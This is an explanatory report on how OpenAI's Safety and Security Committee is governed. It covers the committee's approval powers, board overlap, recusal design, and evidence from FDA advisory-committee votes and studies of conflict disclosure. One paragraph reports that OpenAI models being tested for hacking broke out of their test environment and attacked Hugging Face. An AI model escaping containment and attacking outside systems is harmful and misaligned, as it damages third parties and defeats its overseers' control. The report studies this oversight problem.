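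Under both agreements, the SSC remains a committee of the non-profit and oversees safety across the whole group. It can halt a release or require milder mitigation measures, which might include a stricter filter or a smaller group of users. The committee oversees both the development and deployment of models, but the only halt mentioned in either document is a halt to release.

The California memorandum also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the commercial company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. An approval right normally means that the company cannot act without the committee's consent. If this one does, a release must wait when the committee cannot meet. Under OpenAI's published framework, by contrast, the chief executive's decision stands unless someone overrides it.

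Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI somewhat supports the idea that releases wait for the committee. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony but notes that the contract is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company was required to wait or chose to.

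The rules on the SSC's membership are looser than those on its powers. The SSC's chair and at least one other Foundation director must stay off the commercial company's board, but that other director need not belong to the SSC. Everyone else on the committee may sit on both boards. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's summary bars the chief executive or other employees from the SSC. Unless the unpublished consent does so, the Foundation's board could put them back on the committee, though it might first have to notify Delaware, as it must before significant changes in governance.

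On safety and security issues, the agreements also require the commercial company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The same restriction applies to the SSC's members when they act for the committee.

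This provision replaces the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, so on safety questions their shares create the same conflict as they would on a committee devoted to safety. But it limits what directors may consider and not what they may own, and nobody can observe which considerations moved them. OpenAI also has not published how it decides what counts as a safety and security issue. For example, one director could see a decision to ship a month early as a commercial matter, while another could see it as a safety matter.

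### The one-year deadlines

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025 and had a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. The two directors it added in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the US government on AI and recuses himself from OpenAI matters in that role.

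Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version of the commitment, which calls for two directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the commercial board. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP [non-profit] director" besides the chair. On a strict reading, "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not, and who would have had to give up a seat on the commercial board. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the agreement's first year, accepts that his appointment met the requirement. The reading still matters in practice, because moving an existing director would have reduced the number of people serving on both boards, and adding a new one did not.

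The memorandum also requires the commercial company to report publicly, at least once a year, on its progress towards the mission. The first report was due by 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain found that none had appeared by early September. Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training on their duties to each. The commercial company's chief compliance officer gives this training with outside lawyers, so an employee of the company the Foundation oversees helps teach these directors how to be loyal to the Foundation. OpenAI does not have to announce that the training took place.

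### What an observer can do

Christiano is a non-voting observer on the commercial board, and Kolter has observer's rights there as chair of the SSC. The memorandum entitles the chair to attend every meeting of that board and its committees, and to receive everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other safety material they get. It does not guarantee Christiano the same rights, so his access depends on whatever terms OpenAI has given him.

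An observer who learns that managers have brought a launch forward can tell the SSC, which can stop the launch. Observers also generally don't owe the commercial company's stockholders the duties a director does, so they have one fewer loyalty to manage. But they cannot vote against a bad plan, and they don't have the right to inspect a company's books and records that Delaware law gives directors.

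Observers also learn only what reaches the boardroom. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for their hacking abilities broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the attack, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. During that week, the board's papers could not have alerted an observer, because the managers who supply them did not know. Somebody could have passed on the June warning, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC.

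California sued over the attack on 16 November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation and the commercial company as defendants and alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models "without proper oversight". No court has yet ruled on that allegation, but the attack shows that a model can cause harm before anyone asks the committee to review its release.

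### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation's board has eleven members, and all except Kolter and Christiano also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, who studies non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the arrangement stronger than earlier proposals, under which the non-profit would mainly have handed out grants.

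The overlap weakens the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the commercial company's directors, because nine of the eleven people who hold that power would be judging themselves and their closest colleagues. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the power would mean little if the shared directors became loyal mainly to the company. It also points out that the commercial company's stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. A shared director who votes on the SSC for an expensive delay could therefore lose the commercial seat, a risk Kolter and Christiano don't face because they don't sit on the commercial board.

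The balance may be closer on the SSC itself. If the three other members OpenAI named in September 2024 still serve, Kolter and Christiano are two of five members, one short of a majority.

The memorandum requires most of the commercial company's directors to be independent, which in principle limits the damage from the overlap. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. This test is broader than the stock exchange's fixed limits, but the commercial board decides who meets it. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so a lenient board could find that everyone else qualifies. Vélez and Vince both run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. D'Angelo, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, owns equity in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two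 months after the memorandum. Kolter and Christiano could judge whether such ties compromise a director's judgement more credibly than the directors who have them.

Overlap between the SSC and the commercial company's board has practical advantages. Directors hear about launch dates, budgets and contracts while plans can still change, and they can demand documents that an observer cannot. They also know the managers well enough to notice when a confident presentation leaves something out. A well-intentioned committee made up entirely of outsiders might learn of a problem too late. A commercial board that shares members with the SSC may also be less inclined to resist when the SSC orders a delay.

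These are good reasons to have some shared directors, but not nine out of eleven, since one or two could pass on the information. Observers already provide part of the same information, and the memorandum entitles the Foundation to reasonable access to the commercial company's research, models and employees, free of charge. If the two organisations disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board has the final say. This right is strong on paper, but nine of the directors who would enforce it also direct the company that has to provide the access.

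Ending the overlap would still leave the Foundation with financial interests. It owned 26% of the commercial company at the restructuring, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC towards speed. The temptation is weaker than it would be with a personal shareholding, because the money would go to charity and not to the committee's members. The Foundation is also a stockholder, so the ban on weighing stockholders' financial interests appears to cover its own gains. But a director might still believe that a richer Foundation could do more good for humanity, and so treat a profitable release as part of the mission.

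### Independence and technical knowledge

When OpenAI removed its staff from the Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, the committee became more independent but lost technical knowledge. Its members in May had included the people who ran the company's safety work. After the change, it had one machine learning specialist, alongside a technology executive, a general and a corporate lawyer.

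A committee without specialists can misread the evidence. Suppose managers report that a model failed at a dangerous hacking task in 95% of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 times still has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. A specialist would ask how many attempts an attacker could make. Other members might not think to ask, and managers who want to launch the model have little reason to raise it.

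An employee on the committee would probably know what to ask, but might also have designed the test or might report to the executive who wants the launch. Employees with either conflict can give evidence to the committee without having a vote.

Kolter's testimony suggests that a safety committee with no employees as members can act. OpenAI's committee obtained delays, and he said the company had not pushed back. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The company may not have pushed back because managers respect the committee, or because it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

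Former employees can offer both expertise and independence, although their knowledge goes out of date as their ties weaken. A stock exchange looks back three years for past employment when judging independence. Three years before Christiano's appointment, OpenAI's best model was GPT-4. Christiano had left the company five years before his appointment, but he stayed involved in the subject through his government work on evaluating advanced models.

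In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. These are opinions and not a conflict of interest, though some investors may see them as bias against releases.

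Two specialists are safer than one, because a committee with a single expert loses its technical judgement whenever that person is ill or has a conflict. But all the SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the commercial company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the SSC's members have to rely on that company's employees to analyse its test results, their independence matters less. A few technical staff on the Foundation's payroll would help, and the Foundation could afford them, with a stake worth close to $200 billion by September 2026.

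Outside assessors could also give the SSC current technical knowledge. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. To inform the SSC, the assessors would need to be able to take their findings to the committee without first getting management's permission.

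## Recusal: who steps aside, who decides it, and what it involves

Membership rules cannot deal with a conflict that appears only when a particular matter comes up. OpenAI's governance page, *Our structure*, lists ten of the Foundation's eleven directors as independent, including two who run companies that are OpenAI customers. Those two may have a good deal at stake in a decision about a product their companies depend on, even if they have nothing at stake in most others.

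A recusal rule must specify what triggers a recusal, who decides whether the trigger applies, what the member must stay out of, how long the recusal lasts and what goes on record. A weak choice on any one of these can make the rule ineffective.

### The trigger

OpenAI has dealings with Helion, a company trying to generate electricity by nuclear fusion. Sam Altman holds a significant stake in Helion and chaired its board until recently, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The *OpenAI Report Card* puts the stake at about $1.7 billion, and Altman's total holdings in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. When Elon Musk's lawyers questioned him about these relationships at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Altman said he had fully disclosed his conflicts and had recused himself from transactions as appropriate, the Mendocino Voice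 reported.

OpenAI has not published its rule for when recusal is appropriate. If a rule simply requires recusal for "a conflict of interest", members can conclude that they don't have one. A rule limited to shares in the company itself is easier to apply but doesn't cover a stake in a supplier. A safer rule lists some interests that always require recusal, such as owning part of a business the company is contracting with, and adds a general clause for the rest.

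The committee also has to know about its members' interests, preferably before the week of a launch. For its scientific panel on AI, the United Nations assessed candidates' declarations of interests before nominating 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, and agreed on recusals and other measures where necessary (Kahl, 2026, *One Expert, Many Seats*).

### Who decides

A member who decides on their own recusal usually knows most about the interest but has the strongest reason to play it down. A chair can decide quickly, unless the chair has the conflict. Bret Taylor, for example, chairs both of OpenAI's boards and runs Sierra, which buys models from OpenAI. The other members could decide together, but they may be lenient if they expect to need the same favour later, or harsh if they want to exclude the member's vote.

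Outside lawyers have no vote, but whoever hires them may influence their advice. If the commercial company's lawyers advised the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on recusals, the company would have a say in who oversees it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

A ruling on whether someone has a conflict can also determine the outcome of the vote. At Anthropic, for instance, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict.

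A sound rule would require the member to disclose the interest and let the members without a conflict decide whether the member must step aside, with advice from the committee's own lawyer and no vote for the member in question. It should also let a challenged member stay until the others have ruled, because otherwise an accusation on the morning of a vote would be enough to remove someone.

### Votes, discussions, papers and informal contact

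Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified about a proposal for OpenAI to buy a large amount of energy from Helion. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had disclosed their interests in Helion to the board and did not vote on the deal. Zilis still considered it an outlier among the deals the board had seen, because Helion had not shown that its technology worked at scale. She is the mother of several of Musk's children, so she was not a neutral witness.

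A ban only on voting would have left both executives free to propose the deal, argue for it and lobby other directors. Six Republican state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to investigate allegations that Altman pressured OpenAI to invest in companies he partly owned, including Helion, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. The allegations are unproven, but if an executive did press for a deal in this way, leaving the room for the vote would not undo the influence.

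Conflicted members should leave before the discussion starts, because staff are unlikely to call a supplier unreliable in front of their chief executive if he owns a large part of it. Conflicted members should not receive the papers either, since they could use them to help their other businesses or lobby colleagues. Informal contact is the hardest part to police, especially when the member is a chief executive who works every day with the people preparing the decision. The US criminal statute on government conflicts of interest addresses some of this by covering recommendations, advice and investigations as well as decisions.

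Even a full recusal may not cover influence that a member had earlier. Kahl describes the case of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British government programme that funds AI safety research. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, won a grant of up to £697,756 from the programme. The government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants. But the board's advisers guide the programme's direction, and someone who helps set priorities could favour a later application. Kahl does not accuse Bengio of this, and Bengio may not have had a chance to shape the first call for applications, because it came out on the day the government announced the board.

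A member of a safety committee could similarly help write an easy test, then recuse themselves when a model they have a stake in is tested. The recusal should cover the choice of test as well as the verdict.

### Duration and records

Recusal should apply to a model or contract for as long as the committee deals with it. A committee may approve a testing plan for a model in March, review the results in May, clear the release in June and consider new restrictions in August. A member who steps aside only in June can influence the other three decisions. A member who sells their shares the day before the vote should not automatically return, because they may have spent months forming a view while they owned the shares. OpenAI has cooling-off periods for its outside assessors, and a committee could adopt them for its members.

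The minutes should state the interest, who ruled on it, and when the member left and returned. Without this record, nobody can check whether the committee treated an ally the same way as a critic. In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked which interests the Alignment Project's advisers had declared and what recusal arrangements had applied. Kahl notes that the government's answer addressed neither point.

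In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) told OpenAI's Sam Altman that it was investigating potential conflicts of interest involving non-profits' investments in other companies. The committee asked for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies and a briefing from the official who oversees executives' and directors' conflicts, ArcaMax reported.

### OpenAI's 2019 voting rule

OpenAI once published a rule on which directors could vote. In March 2019 it created a for-profit partnership, controlled by its non-profit board, and capped the returns that the limited partners (investors and employees) could receive. OpenAI (2019) announced that only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on any matter in which "the interests of limited partners and OpenAI Nonprofit's mission may conflict", such as payouts to the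 limited partners.

This trigger was broad. It counted ordinary financial stakes, which Delaware's test of a disinterested director ignores when all stockholders gain alike, and it applied whenever interests might conflict. A decision to release a profitable but risky model would probably have triggered recusal. Because the number of directors with stakes was limited, most of the board could always vote.

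The announcement also did not specify who judged whether interests might conflict, or whether directors with stakes could join the discussion. Reid Hoffman was a director and his charitable foundation was an investor, but the announcement did not explain whether the foundation's stake counted as his. The rule would not have covered a director's shares in Helion, because those were not a stake in the partnership.

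OpenAI warned in 2019 that it might change these arrangements. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm, by then a limited liability company, into a public benefit corporation. Neither the California Attorney General's memorandum nor OpenAI's current page on its structure repeats the voting rule or the limit on directors with stakes. The memorandum provides for "conflict of interest policies", but Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not disclosed their details. OpenAI might have kept the old rule in one of those policies or dropped it.

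The nearest public replacement is the mission-only requirement for safety and security decisions. It binds every director, including those who own no shares, but compliance is harder to check than under the 2019 rule, which an outsider could have checked with the minutes and a list of shareholdings. It is also narrower. Not For Private Gain regretted in November 2025 that it does not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

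### Christiano's two roles

When Paul Christiano joined the SSC in September 2026, he was also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates advanced models. According to a footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, as a government adviser he will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations.

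The ban on evaluations also covers models from OpenAI's competitors. Without that coverage, Christiano could have seen a rival's confidential test results or influenced a finding that held back a rival's release. The ban is easy to apply because nobody has to weigh his interest in each evaluation. However, the government loses an experienced evaluator, and the ban may not cover everything that affects OpenAI. For example, a testing standard for the whole industry might not count as an OpenAI-related matter.

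OpenAI has not published a matching recusal rule for Christiano's work on the SSC. The announcement contains none, and he did not mention recusal in his personal statement on joining the board. One reason may be that the federal conflict statute bars government employees from matters in which an organisation they serve as a director has a financial interest, but does not regulate what they do on a company's committee.

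Suppose CAISI finds that the safeguards on an OpenAI model are weak, and OpenAI's managers dispute the finding. On the SSC, Christiano would have to judge the work of an agency he advises. He might trust its staff too readily, or be too hard on them in order to show his independence. He might also know something relevant that he is not allowed to tell the committee.

This is mainly a conflict of obligation, and he has no evident financial stake. If he had to step aside whenever the government had tested a model, the SSC could be without one of its two specialists when it makes its most important decisions. A narrower rule would let him vote on releases but keep him out of decisions about whether OpenAI should contest a CAISI finding or what it should ask of the agency. OpenAI may already have an unpublished arrangement like this.

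### When every member has a conflict

Sometimes a strict recusal rule would leave nobody to decide. The rule of necessity is a legal doctrine that lets people with a conflict decide when no unconflicted body is available. The best-known American example is the Supreme Court case *United States v. Will* (1980). In four successive years, Congress had blocked or reduced pay rises for federal judges and other senior officials. A group of judges sued, arguing that the Constitution forbids Congress to cut a judge's pay.

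A federal statute requires judges to step aside from cases in which they have a financial interest. Every federal judge, including the justices of the Supreme Court, had a financial interest in this case, so nobody could have heard it if they had all stepped aside. The Court held that the statute did not override the rule of necessity, which it traced back to an English case of 1430. It ruled for the judges on two of the four years and against them on the other two.

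If every member of an AI company's internal safety committee holds equity, the committee has a weaker case than the judges did for relying on necessity, in this case to approve a release. No other body could have decided the judges' case, but a company usually has a board that can appoint a committee of people without equity. The company also created the problem itself by paying the whole committee in shares and naming no alternative. If it could still rely on necessity, it could escape its recusal rule by making sure that everyone had a conflict.

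An internal committee that only advises doesn't need the doctrine, because it can disclose its members' holdings, give its advice and leave the decision to someone else.

Necessity is a stronger reason to let conflicted members act in an emergency. If criminals start using a released model to attack hospitals on a Friday night and the directors without equity cannot meet until Monday, the staff committee should be able to restrict the model at once. Its members would be acting against their financial interest, so their shares give little reason to distrust the decision, and the directors can review it on Monday. A release can usually wait until then. A company could therefore let conflicted members impose a temporary restriction but not approve a release.

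### Substitutes, outside bodies, waivers and hearings

A committee can often avoid relying on necessity by replacing a conflicted member. Delaware's corporation law lets a board name alternate committee members in advance. A company's bylaws may also let the remaining members unanimously choose another director for one meeting. Naming alternates early is safer because once a dispute has started, everyone knows how each candidate is likely to vote.

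Substitution works less well for the SSC. The law requires the substitute to be a director, and every Foundation director except Zico Kolter and Christiano also sits on the commercial company's board. A replacement for either of them would therefore be less independent and probably less expert.

Referring the matter to an outside body can add independence and expertise. This suits questions of fact, such as whether a test was hard enough, but a company is less likely to let outsiders make the final decision. Outsiders also need time and access to confidential material, and they may have conflicts too. An assessor that wants to keep working inside OpenAI has a reason to avoid upsetting the company's managers.

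A waiver lets the conflicted member take part in full. US law allows one for experts on federal advisory committees if the official who appoints them certifies in writing that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. A safety committee could require the same certification, along with an explanation of why no one else could take the member's place. The person who signs should be neither the member nor a manager who wants the release. Waivers let the committee keep the member's expertise but leave the conflict in place, and if it grants them routinely, its recusal rule will have little effect.

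When a technical expert has a conflict of interest, it is usually better for the committee to hear from them first and then vote without them. A committee could do this with engineers who hold equity, for example. The expert should leave before the others discuss the evidence, but may already have framed the problem in a way that favours one answer. Hearing from a second expert can reduce this risk, and the committee can put any later questions in writing to keep a record of the answers.

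A small committee may need to combine these methods by hearing the conflicted expert and then seating a substitute for the vote. A waiver makes sense only if nobody else could cast an informed vote.

### Recusal as a tactic

Recusal can protect a decision from bias, but it can also change the outcome. If a halt needs three votes from a committee of five, removing a supporter has the same effect as persuading that member to vote against it. Managers who want to release a model therefore have a reason to look for conflicts among the committee's most cautious members. If they cannot find a financial conflict, they may argue that one of these members has prejudged the question.

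Members can also use recusal to protect themselves. A director with the deciding vote on an expensive delay may expect investors' anger if the delay passes, and public blame if it is voted down and the model causes harm. Declaring a minor conflict avoids both and looks honourable. Other members rarely have a reason to challenge a colleague who offers to leave, so the rule should give them one, for example by requiring them to decide whether to approve voluntary recusals on the same evidence as any other, and by making members without a real conflict stay.

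Two American cases about the Federal Trade Commission help show when prejudgment is a fair objection. In 1970 a federal appeals court set aside the commission's ruling against a chain of finishing schools accused of deceptive advertising. While the case was still before him, the commission's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, had given a speech that appeared to condemn the schools' advertisements. The court held that he should not have taken part in the decision.

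In 1979 the same court let a later chairman, Michael Pertschuk, take part in making rules on television advertising to children, although he had publicly criticised such advertising. To disqualify an official from making a general rule, the court required clear and convincing evidence that the official's mind was unalterably closed. Dixon was judging what particular companies had done, while Pertschuk was helping to set policy, and officials who set policy normally already have opinions about it.

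### Telling a conflict from an unwelcome opinion

To judge whether a member should step aside, a committee can consider what the member would gain or lose from each possible decision and how far the member has already decided the matter. As with any suspected conflict, it should consider the gains and losses first. If the member has something specific at stake, the recusal rule applies.

When the objection is to a member's opinion, the committee should ask whether the member has already reached a conclusion about the disputed facts of this case, and what evidence could change it. It should also ask whether it would exclude a member who held the opposite view just as firmly. If a director may vote after telling investors that a model is safe, a colleague who has called it dangerous should be able to vote too.

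Christiano is a good test case for this because he criticised the whole industry's handling of loss-of-control risk when he joined the board. In November he went further, arguing on a podcast that developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security was too weak to prevent theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He said fixing it would take months, possibly a year, and added that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

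He has no known financial interest in a pause. But he founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the problem he warns about, and greater public concern might help it raise money. That benefit would be general and uncertain, so disclosure should be enough unless a decision affects the centre directly.

His opinions also don't settle how he would vote on a particular model. They concern the whole industry, and he might still approve a model with modest abilities and good safeguards. He has cited evidence that changed his view, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month, which suggests that his mind is not closed. Under the test, he should vote on releases.

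The case is harder if the SSC has to decide whether OpenAI should stop improving its algorithms until its security is better, because he has already answered that question in public. But that is a policy question, closer to Pertschuk's case than to Dixon's. OpenAI appointed him knowing that he had strong views on risk, and if he were asked to step aside, the SSC would lose the judgement OpenAI appointed him for.

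An inquiry into a particular security breach would be different. Christiano said on the podcast that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the SSC had to decide whether OpenAI's managers were at fault for such a breach, the managers could reasonably object that he had described the disputed facts before hearing the case. He could give the committee his evidence and let the other members decide.

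## Does excluding conflicted members change decisions?

No AI company has published voting records from a safety decision body, so outsiders cannot compare such a body's decisions with and without conflicted members. The best evidence comes from other expert committees, especially those that advise the US government on drugs. Laboratory experiments on conflicted advisers and studies of company buyouts provide further evidence. In the main study of drug committees, removing the conflicted members' votes often narrowed the majority for a drug but never reversed a result.

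### Votes on drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts questions such as whether to approve a new drug. Members declare their financial interests before each meeting, and the agency either recuses those with a conflict or gives them a waiver to take part. The drug's maker, called the sponsor, presents its case but has no vote. Researchers can study these panels because they meet in public and the transcripts show how members voted.

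*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) covered all 221 meetings that 16 of these committees held from 2001 to 2004. It came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for fuller disclosure. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict. Of all individual attendances (one person at one meeting), 28% involved a disclosed conflict. The FDA recused members only 22 times, about 1% of their attendances, and the transcripts recorded a reason in four of those cases.

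The researchers took 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug and recounted each vote without the conflicted members and consultants. The recount was less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, typically by three votes, more favourable at eight and no different at four. The remaining meetings had no conflicted voters to remove. The majority did not change sides at any of the 76 meetings, partly because 34 of the votes were unanimous and removing a few votes cannot reverse a unanimous result.

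The researchers also compared people who voted at the same meeting. Those with any conflict were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than those without one (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%). The effect was clearest among people with ties to the sponsor's competitors, who were 20% more likely to support the drug even though its approval could hurt the companies that paid them. People with ties to the sponsor showed no clear tendency either way, but only 11 meetings had the mix of votes needed to measure one.

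Lurie and colleagues suggested that the FDA might have screened out the worst conflicts with sponsors, or that a tie to any drug company might indicate a generally favourable attitude to the industry. If the second explanation is right, a recusal rule that covers only stakes in the product under review will leave much of the bias in place.

Excluding conflicted members would have changed the outcome of a 2005 FDA committee meeting on the risks of three painkillers. Voters who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for everyone else. Without the conflicted voters, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting fell just outside the study's period, and would have been excluded anyway because the FDA classified it as a general meeting.

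### Ties to one company or several

In a larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast on 1,168 questions from 1997 to 2011. She estimated how each kind of financial tie changed the odds that a member would vote for the sponsor.

| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to members with no ties | p-value |
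|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Sponsor's advisory board only | 4.97 | 0.005 |

If a member without ties were equally likely to vote either way, odds of 1.49 would mean about a 60% chance of voting for the sponsor, and odds of 4.97 about an 83% chance. AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* reports a similar estimate from a later talk by the same researcher. In that estimate, a financial tie to the sponsor may raise the likelihood of a vote for approval by ten percentage points.

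Pham-Kanter concluded that ties to the sponsor alone bias members and that ties to several companies do not. One possible reason is that a member with ties to several companies depends less on any one of them. However, the difference between the two groups is less certain than the p-values suggest, because one result can be statistically significant and the other not without a significant difference between them. A rough calculation from the published figures, treating the two estimates as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.37 for the difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

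The advisory-board result is much larger, but it has more than one possible explanation. Serving on a company's board may make experts favour its products, or the company may invite experts who already do.

### What exclusion did to expertise

Replacing conflicted members also changes what a committee knows. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, studied the same FDA committees and found that conflicted members were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but significantly less likely under a broader one. Members' characteristics, such as expertise, explained their votes better than their finances did.

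The study also looked at a law that in effect excluded conflicted members, apparently the 2007 act that capped the number of waivers. Cooper and Golec report that members' average expertise fell sharply afterwards and votes for approval increased. Less expert members may have found it harder to spot weaknesses in a sponsor's case, but other changes over the same years, such as a different mix of drugs, could also have increased favourable votes.

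Congress removed the cap in 2012, but recusals and waivers remain uncommon. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers 17 meetings of the committees that consider opioids. Between June 2018 and May 2025, the FDA sent members 496 invitations to these meetings. There were 15 recusals, about 3% of invitations. The FDA granted one waiver, to a member with $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. It also let members take part seven times despite a relationship that might make them look partial.

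These figures don't show whether the FDA set the right threshold for recusal. In 2019 the agency withdrew its guidance on how it judges financial conflicts and had not replaced it by March 2026, so outsiders could not tell which interests would have led to a recusal.

Some ties also fall outside the usual financial checks. Most drug committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who seldom take money from drug companies but often help run charities that do. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined these ties at 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group with drug-company funding, and at 11%, the sponsor itself funded the group. Whether these ties affected any votes is still unknown.

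### What voting records cannot show

A higher rate of votes for approval does not prove bias. Companies hire people who understand their field, so members with ties may also know more. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) set out to model this possibility. A cardiologist who has run a sponsor's trial might support its drug out of loyalty, or because she can tell that a worrying side effect has a harmless cause. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need some measure of whether the drug deserved approval.

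Recusal is also not random. In the period that Lurie and colleagues studied, the FDA automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in affected companies. The conflicted members who voted therefore had relatively mild conflicts, and we can infer little from their votes about how people with larger stakes would have voted. Comparing meetings with and without recusals would not solve the problem, because recusals are more likely when a drug comes from a company that employs many of the field's experts, and such drugs may differ from others in quality.

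Recounting the votes without conflicted members also assumes that everyone else would have voted the same way if those members had been absent. This is doubtful when one of them is the committee's leading authority on the subject. Lurie and colleagues partly addressed this by checking whether meetings with a larger share of conflicted people were more favourable to the drug, and they found no relationship. But a test on 76 meetings could miss a moderate effect, and this one didn't account for how much each conflicted person influenced the others.

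Votes are an imperfect measure of what a committee decided. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, a study of the FDA's cancer-drug committee, was prompted by the concern that yes-or-no votes may not capture members' uncertainty or the substance of their discussion. The votes are also only advisory, although Daval and colleagues (2023) reported in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* that the FDA followed them in most cases between 2010 and 2021. When the agency and its advisers disagreed, the agency was more often the one favouring approval. So even if a recusal had turned a narrow yes into a narrow no, the FDA might still have approved the drug.

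### Disclosure instead of exclusion

Most conflicted members of the drug committees declared their interest and then took part as usual. Disclosure lets the committees keep these members' expertise, and in theory their colleagues can allow for any bias, but experiments give reasons to doubt that this works.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had participants estimate the value of a jar of coins and paid them more for more accurate estimates. Each estimator received a suggestion from an adviser who had better information about the jar. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high. Only some of the estimators paired with the second group of advisers learned how their adviser was paid.

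Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They ended up with less money than estimators who received no warning, and the advisers ended up with more.

The researchers proposed two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply to their advice, or they may feel less obliged to be fair once the other person has been warned, an effect called moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported similar results when participants estimated the selling prices of houses in Pittsburgh. In a related test, people judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first, which supports the moral licensing explanation. The evidence for deliberate exaggeration was more mixed, because some advisers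 toned down their advice for fear that an informed listener would reject it.

Sunita Sah repeated the house-price experiment in 2019 and again found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosure. The effects on the people they advised were weaker. Neither study provided much evidence that disclosure made those people's estimates less accurate, but when Sah combined the two studies, people who had received a disclosure were financially worse off.

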